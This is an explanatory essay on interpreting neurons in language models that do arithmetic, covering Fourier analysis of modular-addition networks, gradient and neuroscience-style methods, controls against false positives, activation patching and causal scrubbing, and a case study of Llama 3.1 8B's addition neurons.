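In modular addition, the numbers wrap around, so the transform is right to treat opposite edges of the grid as adjacent. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these early on but could answer the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy called grokking.

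The team first applied a one-dimensional transform to the vectors of the number tokens. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable energy, and later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Frequency 42 means 42 cycles over the 113 numbers. The team then recorded the activations of the 512 MLP neurons. For 433 neurons (85%), the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, together with their products, explained more than 85% of the variance.

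The network's score for each candidate answer c is close to a sum of five waves,

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the αₖ are fitted weights. This formula explains 95% of the variance of the scores. Every wave peaks at the right answer, but one wave alone barely separates it from the competition, since the best wrong answer reaches cos(2π/113), or 0.998, against 1. Each frequency has different runners-up, so adding five waves leaves the right answer clearly ahead.

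To check that the network needs these frequencies, the team took the Fourier transform of the output scores over the whole grid, set chosen frequencies to zero and transformed back. Removing any one of the five raised the loss a lot. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, but the loss was already tiny (0.00000024), so this mainly shows that the removal did no harm. For claims about neurons, the more important test was replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their fitted formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

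### What later work revised

Nanda and colleagues described the neurons' activations as second-degree polynomials of sines and cosines, which means that each neuron seems to combine a and b. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted the pre-activations instead, in networks of one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's pre-activation was simply one wave in a plus one wave in b:

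z(a, b) = cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + φ′)

Here n is the number we divide by, f the neuron's frequency, and φ and φ′ its two phases, which shift the waves sideways. This has no joint part at all. The two descriptions are compatible, because ReLU creates the joint part. On a fine grid, the energy of such a neuron divides as follows (rounded):

| Part of the transform | Pre-activation | Activation after ReLU |
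|---|---|---|
| The a axis | 50% | 38% |
| The b axis | 50% | 38% |
| Sum diagonal | 0% | 11% |
| Difference diagonal | 0% | 11% |

The activation gives the sum and the difference equal weight, so no single neuron of this kind computes the sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how a group of these neurons computes it. Their network has 512 hidden neurons and adds numbers modulo 23. A neuron's weights onto the candidate answers also form a wave, whose phase is exactly twice that of its input wave. Within a group of neurons that share a frequency, the phases are spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up the group's outputs, the parts that depend on a + b reinforce each other and the parts that depend on one number alone cancel.

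He et al. tested this by replacing the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or |x|, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance level for 23 possible answers. The functions that work all have a part that gives the same output for z and −z. In ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, that part is |z|/2. Only this part produces joint terms that don't cancel when summed.

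The rule of one frequency per neuron also has exceptions. McCracken and colleagues found small secondary peaks in narrow networks, which faded as they widened the layers, so a second peak in a neuron's transform may not be noise. In transformers with several layers, the pre-activations of some neurons after the first layer already contained a wave in a + b, as one would expect if an earlier layer had combined a and b.

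Frequencies such as 42 out of 113 are hard to see in a plot because neighbouring numbers fall on very different parts of the wave. McCracken and colleagues therefore reorder the numbers. For a neuron with frequency 3 in addition modulo 59, they move in steps of 20, because 3 × 20 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. Plotted in the order 0, 20, 40, 1, 21 and so on, the activation forms one smooth wave. Reordering the numbers this way for each neuron makes neurons with different frequencies directly comparable.

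The two-wave form also appears when addition is part of a larger task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition prompts that may use variables assigned earlier, such as "b = 17, b + 19". The model's pre-activations matched the formula almost perfectly, though the analysis covers only one training run. It is unclear how far these findings carry over to the addition neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, since ordinary addition doesn't wrap around.

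### A gradient test for two algorithms

Fourier peaks show which waves a network uses but not how it combines them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) describes two ways to do modular addition with the same waves. Both place each number on a circle, with a at the angle θ_a = 2πka/p, where k is the wave's frequency and p is the number we divide by. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as we do when working out the time three hours from now. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and checks which slice of the disc the average falls in. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, so the answer is hard to read from it.

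To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compare two gradients. Let Q be the network's score for answer c, and let E_a and E_b be the vectors of the two number tokens. Gradient symmetry is

s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

If the network starts by averaging E_a and E_b, the gradients with respect to the two vectors are equal, so their similarity is 1 on every input. The Clock multiplies parts of E_a by parts of E_b, so the gradient for each number depends on the other. For one circle, ∂Q/∂E_a points at the angle θ_c − θ_b and ∂Q/∂E_b at θ_c − θ_a. Their similarity is cos(θ_a − θ_b), which ranges from 1 when the numbers are equal to −1 when they are on opposite sides of the circle, and averages 0.

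Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient similarity of 0.99 in a network with constant attention weights and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention, using 100 random combinations of a, b and c. They classified the first as a Pizza and the second as a Clock, although 0.33 is some way above the 0 expected of a perfect Clock. They also checked whether the score of the right answer varies with a − b, as it should in a Pizza, and found that it varied more in the first network.

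Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are two algorithms. They recomputed gradient symmetry over all roughly 205,000 combinations modulo 59 and found that neither test always separates networks with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. When they grouped neurons by strongest frequency in the two-dimensional transform and examined each group's pre-activations together, the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published showed the same disc as the Pizza network.

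In their view, the measure mainly detects whether a neuron's two phases agree. The two-wave formula supports this, because the similarity for such a neuron's pre-activation is cos(φ − φ′), which is 1 when the phases are equal. But their own statistics show a strong difference in gradient symmetry between the two kinds of network, so the measure separates them on average, if not individually. The measure is still useful for studying neurons. Replacing Q with a neuron's pre-activation gives a quick test of whether the neuron responds to both numbers in the same way, and plotting the similarity against a − b avoids the averaging that would hide a Clock.

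### When nobody knows which variables to plot

A grid requires two variables that the researcher has already picked. Active subspaces, a method from engineering, look for the directions in the input that matter. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* describes the ideal case, a function of many inputs that really depends on only a few combinations of them. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) finds those combinations from gradients at a sample of inputs, by averaging the products of every pair of gradient entries:

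C = average of (∇a)(∇a)ᵀ

An eigenvector of C is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue is the neuron's mean squared slope in that direction. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the function is constant in that direction (*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, 2014). For the cosine neuron, every entry of C is 0.20. One eigenvalue is 0.39, for the direction in which x and y rise together, and the other is 0, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The mean gradient was zero, but C shows that the neuron depends only on x + y. A neuron that depends on x − y would have −0.20 in the off-diagonal entries.

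The mean gradient should not be subtracted first, as it would be for an ordinary covariance. A neuron that simply adds up its inputs has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean would leave nothing.

In a language model, x is the vector of one token. You can collect the gradient of the activation for that token on a few hundred prompts, stack the gradients as rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which gives the eigenvectors of C without building C. To interpret a direction, you can project the vectors of all the number tokens onto it and plot the result against the number. If the plot is a wave, its Fourier transform gives the period.

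The method counts directions but doesn't detect joint dependence. A neuron that computes cos x + cos y and one that computes cos x × cos y both give two equal eigenvalues, although the first has no joint part and the second is entirely joint. As with mean squared gradients, small, rapid oscillations can also dominate the result.

### Methods from neuroscience that need no gradients

Neuroscientists can't backpropagate through a brain, so they show an animal random stimuli and examine the ones that came just before the cell fired. The spike-triggered average is the mean of those stimuli. For an artificial neuron, we weight every input by its activation:

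average = Σ a(x) x / Σ a(x)

If the neuron computes a weighted sum followed by a threshold and the inputs are symmetric random noise, this average points in the direction of the weights. The method fails for a neuron that squares its input. Suppose a stimulus takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the neuron responds with 1, 0 and 1. The weighted average is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, the same as the average of all the stimuli, so it shows no sign that the stimulus affects the response, even though the stimulus fully determines it.

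Spike-triggered covariance recovers the dependence by comparing the spread of the stimuli, weighted by the response, with the spread of all the stimuli. The mean square is 1 for the weighted stimuli and 0.67 for all of them. With many inputs, we compute the covariance matrix of the activation-weighted inputs, subtract that of all the inputs and look for eigenvalues far from zero. If the inputs are independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 and the cell squares one combination of them, the weighted stimuli have a variance of 3 along that combination and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Directions that suppress the cell have a variance below 1.

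The average also fails for gated neurons in language models, which roughly multiply g · x by u · x when the gate value is large. For symmetric noise and perpendicular g and u, the inputs that raise the activation cancel out in the average, as they do for the squaring cell. Since the activation can be negative, we average a(x) x xᵀ without dividing by the total activation. This matrix has one positive eigenvalue, for the direction u + g, and one negative eigenvalue, for u − g. The algebra of the gate gives the same two directions.

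These methods need only recorded activations, so a single run over a dataset is enough to analyze every neuron in a layer. Their weakness is that real text is not symmetric noise. If digits nearly always follow dollar signs, the average for a dollar-sign neuron will include digits. Dividing out the input covariance corrects for simple correlations like this, but not for more complicated ones.

### Combinations of many words

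Words are either present or hidden, so they have no periods, but they have their own Fourier transform. It assigns a coefficient to every set T of words:

F(T) = average over all ways of hiding words of a × (−1)^(number of words in T that are hidden)

For a single word, this is half the average drop in activation when we hide the word. For a pair, it measures how much the two words depend on each other.

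| Neuron | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OR | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The sign of the pair's coefficient separates AND from OR, which the variance indices in the previous section couldn't do. The obstacle is again the number of combinations, which doubles with every added word.

*SPEX* (2025) relies on most of these coefficients being close to zero. If only a few are large, an algorithm can find them from a small, carefully chosen set of masks instead of trying every one. SPEX adapts a sparse Fourier algorithm from 2014, whose original form failed on every problem tested in *SPEX*. According to its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle inputs of about 1,000 features.

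*SPEX* also explains why it uses Fourier coefficients instead of the more intuitive AND interactions, which for a pair are

a(both) − a(x₁ only) − a(x₂ only) + a(neither)

If each measured activation has a random error with variance σ², this difference has an error variance of 4σ². The same kind of formula for a set of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 activations, so its error variance is 1,024σ². A Fourier coefficient averages the activations instead, so its error shrinks as the number of masks grows.

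In language models, a large interaction among several words usually comes with sizeable interactions among some of the same words. ProxySPEX uses this regularity by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs for masked prompts and reading the interactions off the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX and reproduces the model's output 20% more faithfully than methods that score words one at a time. The regularity doesn't hold for every function. The exclusive-or neuron has a strong pair interaction but no single-word effects, so a decision tree that chooses one word at a time has no basis for choosing the first.

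Both methods explain a language model's output, but they need only a number for each masked prompt, so they would also work with a neuron's activation. They still have the main problem of masking, which is that the neuron may respond to the gaps left in the prompt.

### Controls

A Fourier transform always has a largest peak, and in number data, peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2 are almost guaranteed. Fu and colleagues found them in the number-token vectors of every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in word vectors that predate large language models. Counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same peaks, presumably because people favour round numbers.

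To test whether the peaks mean anything, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained a simple linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on the last digit (the remainder after dividing by 10) for a transformer. It scored about 0 for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had more period-10 energy. They also trained a transformer on text with every number replaced by a randomly drawn one. Its peaks looked just like the first transformer's, but the classifier did no better than guessing.

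They prove that some energy at the harmonics of a period is necessary for such a classifier to work, but that no amount of it is sufficient. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Give each number from 0 to 99 the value

r + B × m

where r is its last digit and m its tens digit. The average value for each last digit is 1 higher than for the digit before it, whatever B is, so the period-10 energy never changes. If B is 0, the value reveals the last digit. If B is 1, then 19 and 64 both get the value 10, and nobody could recover the digit. If B is 10, the value is the number itself, which isn't periodic at all.

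For a single neuron, you can detect this problem from the share of variance explained, but not from the height of a peak above its neighbours. In the example, period 10 and its harmonics explain 100% of the variance when B is 0, 50% when B is 1 and 1% when B is 10.

Searching many neurons can also produce false positives. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would still yield about 46 false "mod 7 neurons", which appear to respond to a number's remainder after division by 7. A search for mod n neurons should therefore include values of n that are expected to yield none. The number of neurons found at those values estimates how many of the neurons found at other values are false positives.

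For a neuron with period 10, control values that share no factor with 10, such as 7, 9 and 11, are better than 20 or 30. The neuron would also pass a test for n = 20 or n = 30, because a number's remainder after division by either one determines its last digit. Fu and colleagues' classifiers for n = 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to chance even in the networks that had learned the last digit well, which suggests that such values are reasonable controls for models trained on ordinary text.

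A common control is to shuffle the cells of a grid and repeat the transform, but it is easy to pass because shuffling destroys every kind of structure. A neuron that merely fires above 50 would pass by a wide margin without being periodic. A harder test is to fit the wave on one range of numbers and use it, with the same period and phase, to predict the activations on the next range. For Llama 3, a researcher could fit on 0 to 99 and predict 100 to 199, because the model splits the prompt into tokens the same way for both ranges.

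## Testing the claimed dependence by intervention

A researcher can test a neuron's label by changing the input in two ways. Suppose a neuron is labeled as depending only on the last digit of a in "a + b =". Changing a from 36 to 76, or changing b, should leave the activation unchanged. Changing a from 36 to 37 should change it by the amount given in the label. The first test finds properties missing from the label, and the second finds properties in the label that don't affect the activation.

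### Changing everything the label leaves out

To run the first test on many prompts, draw a prompt x at random, then draw a partner x′ at random from the prompts that agree with x on every property the label names. Over many such pairs, compute

share explained = 1 − mean[(a(x) − a(x′))²] / (2 Var(a))

The share is 1 if the label names everything the activation depends on, because the two activations are then always equal. If the label names nothing the activation depends on, x′ is effectively another random prompt, so the mean squared difference is twice the variance and the share is 0. On a full grid, the share equals the variance of the group means divided by the total variance, which is the first-order index of the property the label names.

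Take a unit that outputs 1 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and 0 otherwise, with both numbers from 0 to 99:

| Label | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Depends on the last digit of the sum | 9% |
| Depends on the last digit of a | 9% |
| Depends on the last digits of a and b | 100% |
| Depends on the exact values of a and b | 100% |

Anthropic's researchers first gave the label in the first row to their "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature. Every sum on which the feature fires ends in 5, so reading those examples can't refute the label. Resampling refutes it quickly, because it may replace 36 + 59 with 41 + 54, which also ends in 5, and the activation drops to 0.

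The test is weak in the last row because a label that names more than the activation depends on always passes, so the second prediction is needed. If the exact value of a mattered, changing 36 to 46 would sometimes change the activation, but it never does.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Changing the prompt can change many units' activations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one unit. To do that, a researcher can copy the unit's activation from a run on a source prompt into a run on a base prompt, which is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Geiger (2025) treats patching, causal scrubbing and several related tests as cases of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one.

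Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labelled "years". The base prompt is "The year after 2023 is", the source prompt has another year, and the claim is that for every such pair

output(base prompt, with the neuron's source activation) = output(source prompt)

Suppose a neuron is described as responding to years, and the model is asked which year follows the one in its prompt. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, replacing the neuron's activation with its value from a source prompt containing 1998 should make the model answer 1999. "Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" reports no evidence that neurons with highly rated descriptions in GPT-2 XL pass tests of this kind. The descriptions could still be right about the inputs, because a year may be spread over many neurons, and replacing one of them would then barely change the answer.

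Swapping in the activations that feed into a neuron and then recording the neuron tests what drives it, while swapping in the neuron's own activation and then recording the answer tests how the neuron affects the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored learned features in Gemma 2 on both their inputs and their effects on the output. The input score measures whether the words that activate a feature are the same words it promotes. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of the words that the feature's output vector favours. One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Another, in layer 22, has an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of 0. Features rarely score high on both, and those in the middle layers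 tend to score low on both. A low input score doesn't mean that a feature has no clear input, because a feature that responds reliably to plural nouns and promotes "are" would score 0.

### What to put in the activation's place

Setting an activation to zero is the simplest intervention, but it is often misleading. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Redwood Research argues that when people call a component unimportant, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. The network may still rely on the component's values staying in their usual range. Zero may lie far outside that range, and substituting the mean removes the variation, so Redwood Research substitutes the component's activation on another randomly chosen input.

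Setting neurons to zero and giving them their values from other inputs can lead to opposite conclusions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions changed the preference very little. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and varied by only 0.12 between questions. So the answer depends on these neurons, even though they don't respond to anything that differs between the questions.

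Yavuz also studied questions that need two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the film's main character made three small models favour the intermediate step in 28 of 32 such questions, while copying random neurons' activations never did. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough, which is why *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a patched set "the" mechanism. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the right answer. A swap is therefore better evidence for a label when it produces the answer the label predicts than when it only weakens the original answer.

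### Causal scrubbing

A claim about a whole circuit permits many swaps, and causal scrubbing makes them all in one run. The researcher first writes the claim as a diagram of steps and says which part of the network carries out each step. Redwood Research's example has an input of three numbers. Unit A checks whether the first is above 3, unit B whether the second is, and unit D whether either check succeeded, while unit C is irrelevant. This claim permits two kinds of swap:

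- The researcher can replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both.
- The researcher can replace C's activation, or the second and third numbers as A receives them, with values from any input.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. At each step in the diagram it draws a random input that agrees on that step's result, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. One run can therefore combine dozens of inputs. If the claim is right, the network should perform about as well as before:

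performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A hypothesis about which three attention heads matter and what two of them read recovered 88% of the performance. Replacing the claim about what those two heads read with one about what the third reads recovered 84%, and combining all the claims recovered 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. For a second network, which continues repeated phrases, the standard explanation recovered only 35%. Revising it to let information flow along more paths raised this to 86%.

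Passing the scrubbing test does not prove a claim. If every digit in the dataset follows a dollar sign, scrubbing cannot tell a dollar-sign detector from a digit detector, because both labels permit the same swaps. Scrubbing can also remove something that was hurting the network, which makes an incomplete claim look better than it is. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add whichever details to the claim change the result most.

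The score is also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, admitted being wrong about knowing what "loss explained" meant, and could not say whether a score of 50% meant a mostly correct explanation or a useless one. Shlegeris later judged that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size. For a single neuron, the share of variance explained has a definite meaning, but it doesn't show how much the unexplained part matters to the answer.

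### A network trained on a secret rule

People who explain circuits have usually chosen the task themselves, and may have chosen one with a tidy solution. In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged others to recover them. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. The first network sorted handwritten digits by how much they differed from one particular image.

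The second was a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by a fixed third token, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn simplified it in four steps:

1. They froze the attention pattern at its average over all inputs. The network still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly.
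2. With attention frozen, the residual stream at the last token before the MLP is a constant plus one vector for each number.
3. Two directions in that stream carry nearly all the information about the label. The value along each has the form f(a) + g(b) + c, so it reduces to two lookup tables with one entry per number.
4. The MLP then acts roughly as an AND. The output is 1 when the values along both directions pass their thresholds.

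The rule built from these four tables agrees with the frozen network on 97.9% of pairs and with the full network on 91.5%.

The AND claim says that the other 126 directions don't matter, that only the side of the threshold matters along the two that do, and that when one condition fails, the other direction's value is irrelevant. Each statement permits a resampling in the full network:

| What they resampled | Score |
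|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.6% |
| The other 126 directions | 97.1% |
| Also the two values, within the same side of the threshold | 94.1% |
| Also either value wherever the other condition fails | 94.1% |

The write-up describes the score both as accuracy and as agreement with the original network. Agreement seems more likely, because keeping three directions instead of two scored 99.3%, higher than the network's own accuracy. The maximum score would then be 100%, and the full set of resamplings would lower the score by about six points instead of four and a half.

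These swaps begin at the residual stream, so they test how the network uses the two directions, but not the lookup tables that describe how the directions depend on the input numbers. The evidence for the tables in the full network is the 91.5% agreement, and part of the remaining 8.5% comes from freezing attention.

Neither the tables nor the AND reveals the rule that Casper used. That rule gives each pair (x, y) a score that starts at 0:

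- add 3 if x² < 200√y
- subtract 2 if y² < 600√x
- round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5 and add the result
- add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the score so far is below −3

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not count this as a failure, because they had set out to explain the network, and in their view it had never learned the rule. They thought it had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled in the rest from their neighbours. Casper accepted the solution but concluded, more pessimistically, that if networks mostly interpolate, then neat algorithms like the one for modular addition are the exception, and understanding a network may teach us little about the subject it was trained on. Casper also asked why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries of the rule, which the solution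 doesn't explain.

Another researcher later disputed the claim that the network has no coherent algorithm. Four of its 1,024 MLP neurons, picked by hand, reproduce its answer on 98.7% of pairs. Each follows a rule such as "for certain values of the first number, push toward 0 when the second number is large". Letting just one attention head vary raised the frozen version's agreement with the full network from 92.9% to 97.1%, so that head matters more than the frozen version suggests.

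The two accounts are similar, because if g(b) rises steadily with b, a threshold on f(a) + g(b) is equivalent to a separate cut-off for b at each value of a. Whether a list of cut-offs counts as an algorithm is partly a matter of taste. The tables describe well which inputs these units respond to, but they are long and can't be summarized in a sentence.

### Suppressing features in 36 + 59

In Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, two parallel paths compute the last digit of the sum and its rough size. The researchers tested this account by setting one group of learned features at a time to the negative of its usual activation.

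Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the whole last-digit path, including the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features and those for sums ending in 5. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers did the reverse. These results support the claims about what drives the later features.

The effects on the answer were stranger. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If that explanation were right, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise caution about such interpretations. Both answers stayed in the nineties while the last digit changed, as the two-path account predicts.

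Setting the features to negative activations may have contributed to the odd answers, because these features are zero or positive on real inputs and a negative value puts the model in a state that no prompt produces. As in the ablations that tested the attribution graphs, the setup also guaranteed some of the predicted effects on later features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

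### Testing outside the chosen domain

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at what activates the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature in ordinary text. Besides the journal citation described earlier, they found several places where the feature fired although no sum was written. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. The feature fired where a period had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict that it ended at minute 45. Another was a table of costs that had reached $26,880 and rose by about $9,000 a month, so the next entry began with 35.

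In these examples, a hidden addition explains why the feature fires in unexpected places. Without such an explanation, the feature might be polysemantic, and its label would then hold only for written sums. Lindsey and colleagues tested one example, the citation where the model predicts the year 1995, by replacing the 6-plus-9 features with the features for 9 plus 9. The prediction changed to 1998, as expected from the label.

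Researchers can also test a neuron's label outside the original domain. They run the model on a large body of general text, collect the passages from other domains that strongly activate the neuron, and write down what the label would have to mean in each one. They then edit the passages to test those interpretations. For example, if a neuron labeled "6 plus 9" fires on a citation to volume 36 of a journal, changing the volume to 37 should silence it. If the edits don't have the predicted effect, the claim should be limited to the prompts in the grid.

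### When to accept a label

A label should predict activations on inputs that weren't used to choose it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that explaining a neuron is like machine learning in reverse, because the network is fixed and we search for the concept. The best of many candidate labels can therefore overfit, just as a model can. If the first test used a complete grid, new inputs can come from another template or range of numbers.

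Some of the new inputs should be written to test the label, because random text rarely contains the cases that would refute it. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The usual score uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 5% chance of exposing the mistake. Test sentences expose it reliably if half of them are written to include "2001".

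The label should also score higher than at least one rival label on inputs where the two disagree. Without such inputs, a high score supports both labels equally. For the 6-plus-9 unit, sums such as 41 + 54 distinguish the right label from the rival "the sum ends in 5", because 41 + 54 ends in 5 but its last digits are not 6 and 9.

A random-unit control shows how well a label scores by chance. When Huang and colleagues paired each description with a randomly chosen neuron, the F1 score was 0, against 0.56 for the right neuron. When they allowed a trained weighting of 16 neurons, random sets scored 0.69 and sets chosen for their matching descriptions scored 0.73. A test with that much freedom can find almost any concept almost anywhere. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a similar result for swap tests, in which a flexible enough mapping between a network and an algorithm can find any feature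 in any model. Swapping the activation of one neuron involves no fitted mapping, so it is a good place to start. For claims about the output, Yavuz's results on capital questions show that random neurons must be supplemented with a second control, the same neurons' values from other prompts.

Finally, the claim should include the share of the activation's variance that the label explains and the inputs on which this was measured. A made-up example for a learned feature might read: "At the equals sign of 'a + b =', with both numbers from 100 to 199, the last digits of a and b explain 88% of the variance. The last digit of the sum explains 9%. For the median of 100 random features in the layer, the last digits of a and b explain 2%." Anyone with the model can check these numbers, which also show that 12% of the feature's variance remains unexplained.

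## A complete case: the addition neurons of Llama 3.1 8B

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues published a full account of how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Two explanations seemed possible. The model could treat the months as twelve points on a circle and move six places around from August, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

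*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already reported that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as points on a circle, and argued that models use these circles to calculate.

The model's mistakes suggested otherwise. Over 288 prompts, covering every starting month and every added number from one to twenty-four, it was right 65% of the time. It was always right when the month's number and the added number summed to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they summed to more. If the model were adding on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

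### Finding the layer

The first step was to find where in the network the two inputs meet. Feucht and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one token position and one layer from a source prompt into another prompt. For weekdays, they copied the last token's stream at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday". The model then answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. By layer 15, the number had reached the last token but the weekday had not.

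The weekday arrives by about layer 18, when the number is already there, so copying the whole stream can't move the weekday alone. The team therefore used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace to swap. If R is a matrix whose k columns span the subspace, the swap is

new vector = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

where h is the vector in the original prompt and h′ the vector in the source prompt. Only the part of h inside the subspace changes. Training adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap produces the answer that the hypothesis predicts. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

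The team trained a separate subspace for each task, variable and layer, using 3,584 pairs of prompts, and tested it on 512 others. These are the best success rates around the MLP of layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Added number, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

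The success rate for swapping the starting month drops by about 80 points after the MLP of layer 18, so this MLP is where the model combines the two inputs. The lower success rates for plain addition suggest that its two numbers have already partly merged by then.

The subspaces have at most 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, which limits how easily a trained swap can succeed for the wrong reasons. The next experiment, in which the team moved information between tasks, is a better safeguard against this.

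### A sum, and not a place on a circle

If the model answers months questions by adding, the residual stream after layer 18 should hold the same information for "6 + 8 =" as for "six months after August". Feucht and colleagues replaced the answer subspaces in months prompts with those from addition prompts. The model then gave the month matching the sum about as often as it answers ordinary months questions correctly.

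In the reverse swap, moving the answer from "six months after August" into an addition prompt makes the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave one of the two predicted numbers in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. Month prompts whose sums are 9 and 21 produce different numbers, although both mean September. A circle of twelve months would put 9 and 21 at the same point, so the layer 18 MLP can't be producing one.

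A probe, a simple model fitted to read information from activations, does find the circle at the starting month's token in layer after layer. At the last token, where the calculation happens, a circle for the answer month doesn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25. The two sets of findings are compatible if the model stores a month on a circle, converts it to a number to add, and converts the sum back. Someone who found the circle and stopped there would have been wrong about how the model does the calculation.

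The reverse swap also showed that when the model answers wrongly, it has often added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month. On prompts that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

### Picking 28 neurons out of 14,336

The team now had a layer, a position and a subspace that carries the sum. To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in that subspace:

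overlap = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

The overlap is 1 if the vector lies in the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to the subspace. A random vector scores about 0.06 against a 16-dimensional subspace. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, which is 0.2% of the layer. At the same threshold, there were 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

This step selects neurons by their effect on the output, regardless of what activates them, so the selection does not guarantee the periodic activations found in the next step. The weak point is the 0.4 threshold, which Feucht and colleagues chose by eye from the distribution of scores on the addition task.

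### Averaging by the sum

For each neuron, the team averaged the activation over all prompts with the same sum and plotted it against the sum. The neurons fall into separate groups whose activations repeat as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

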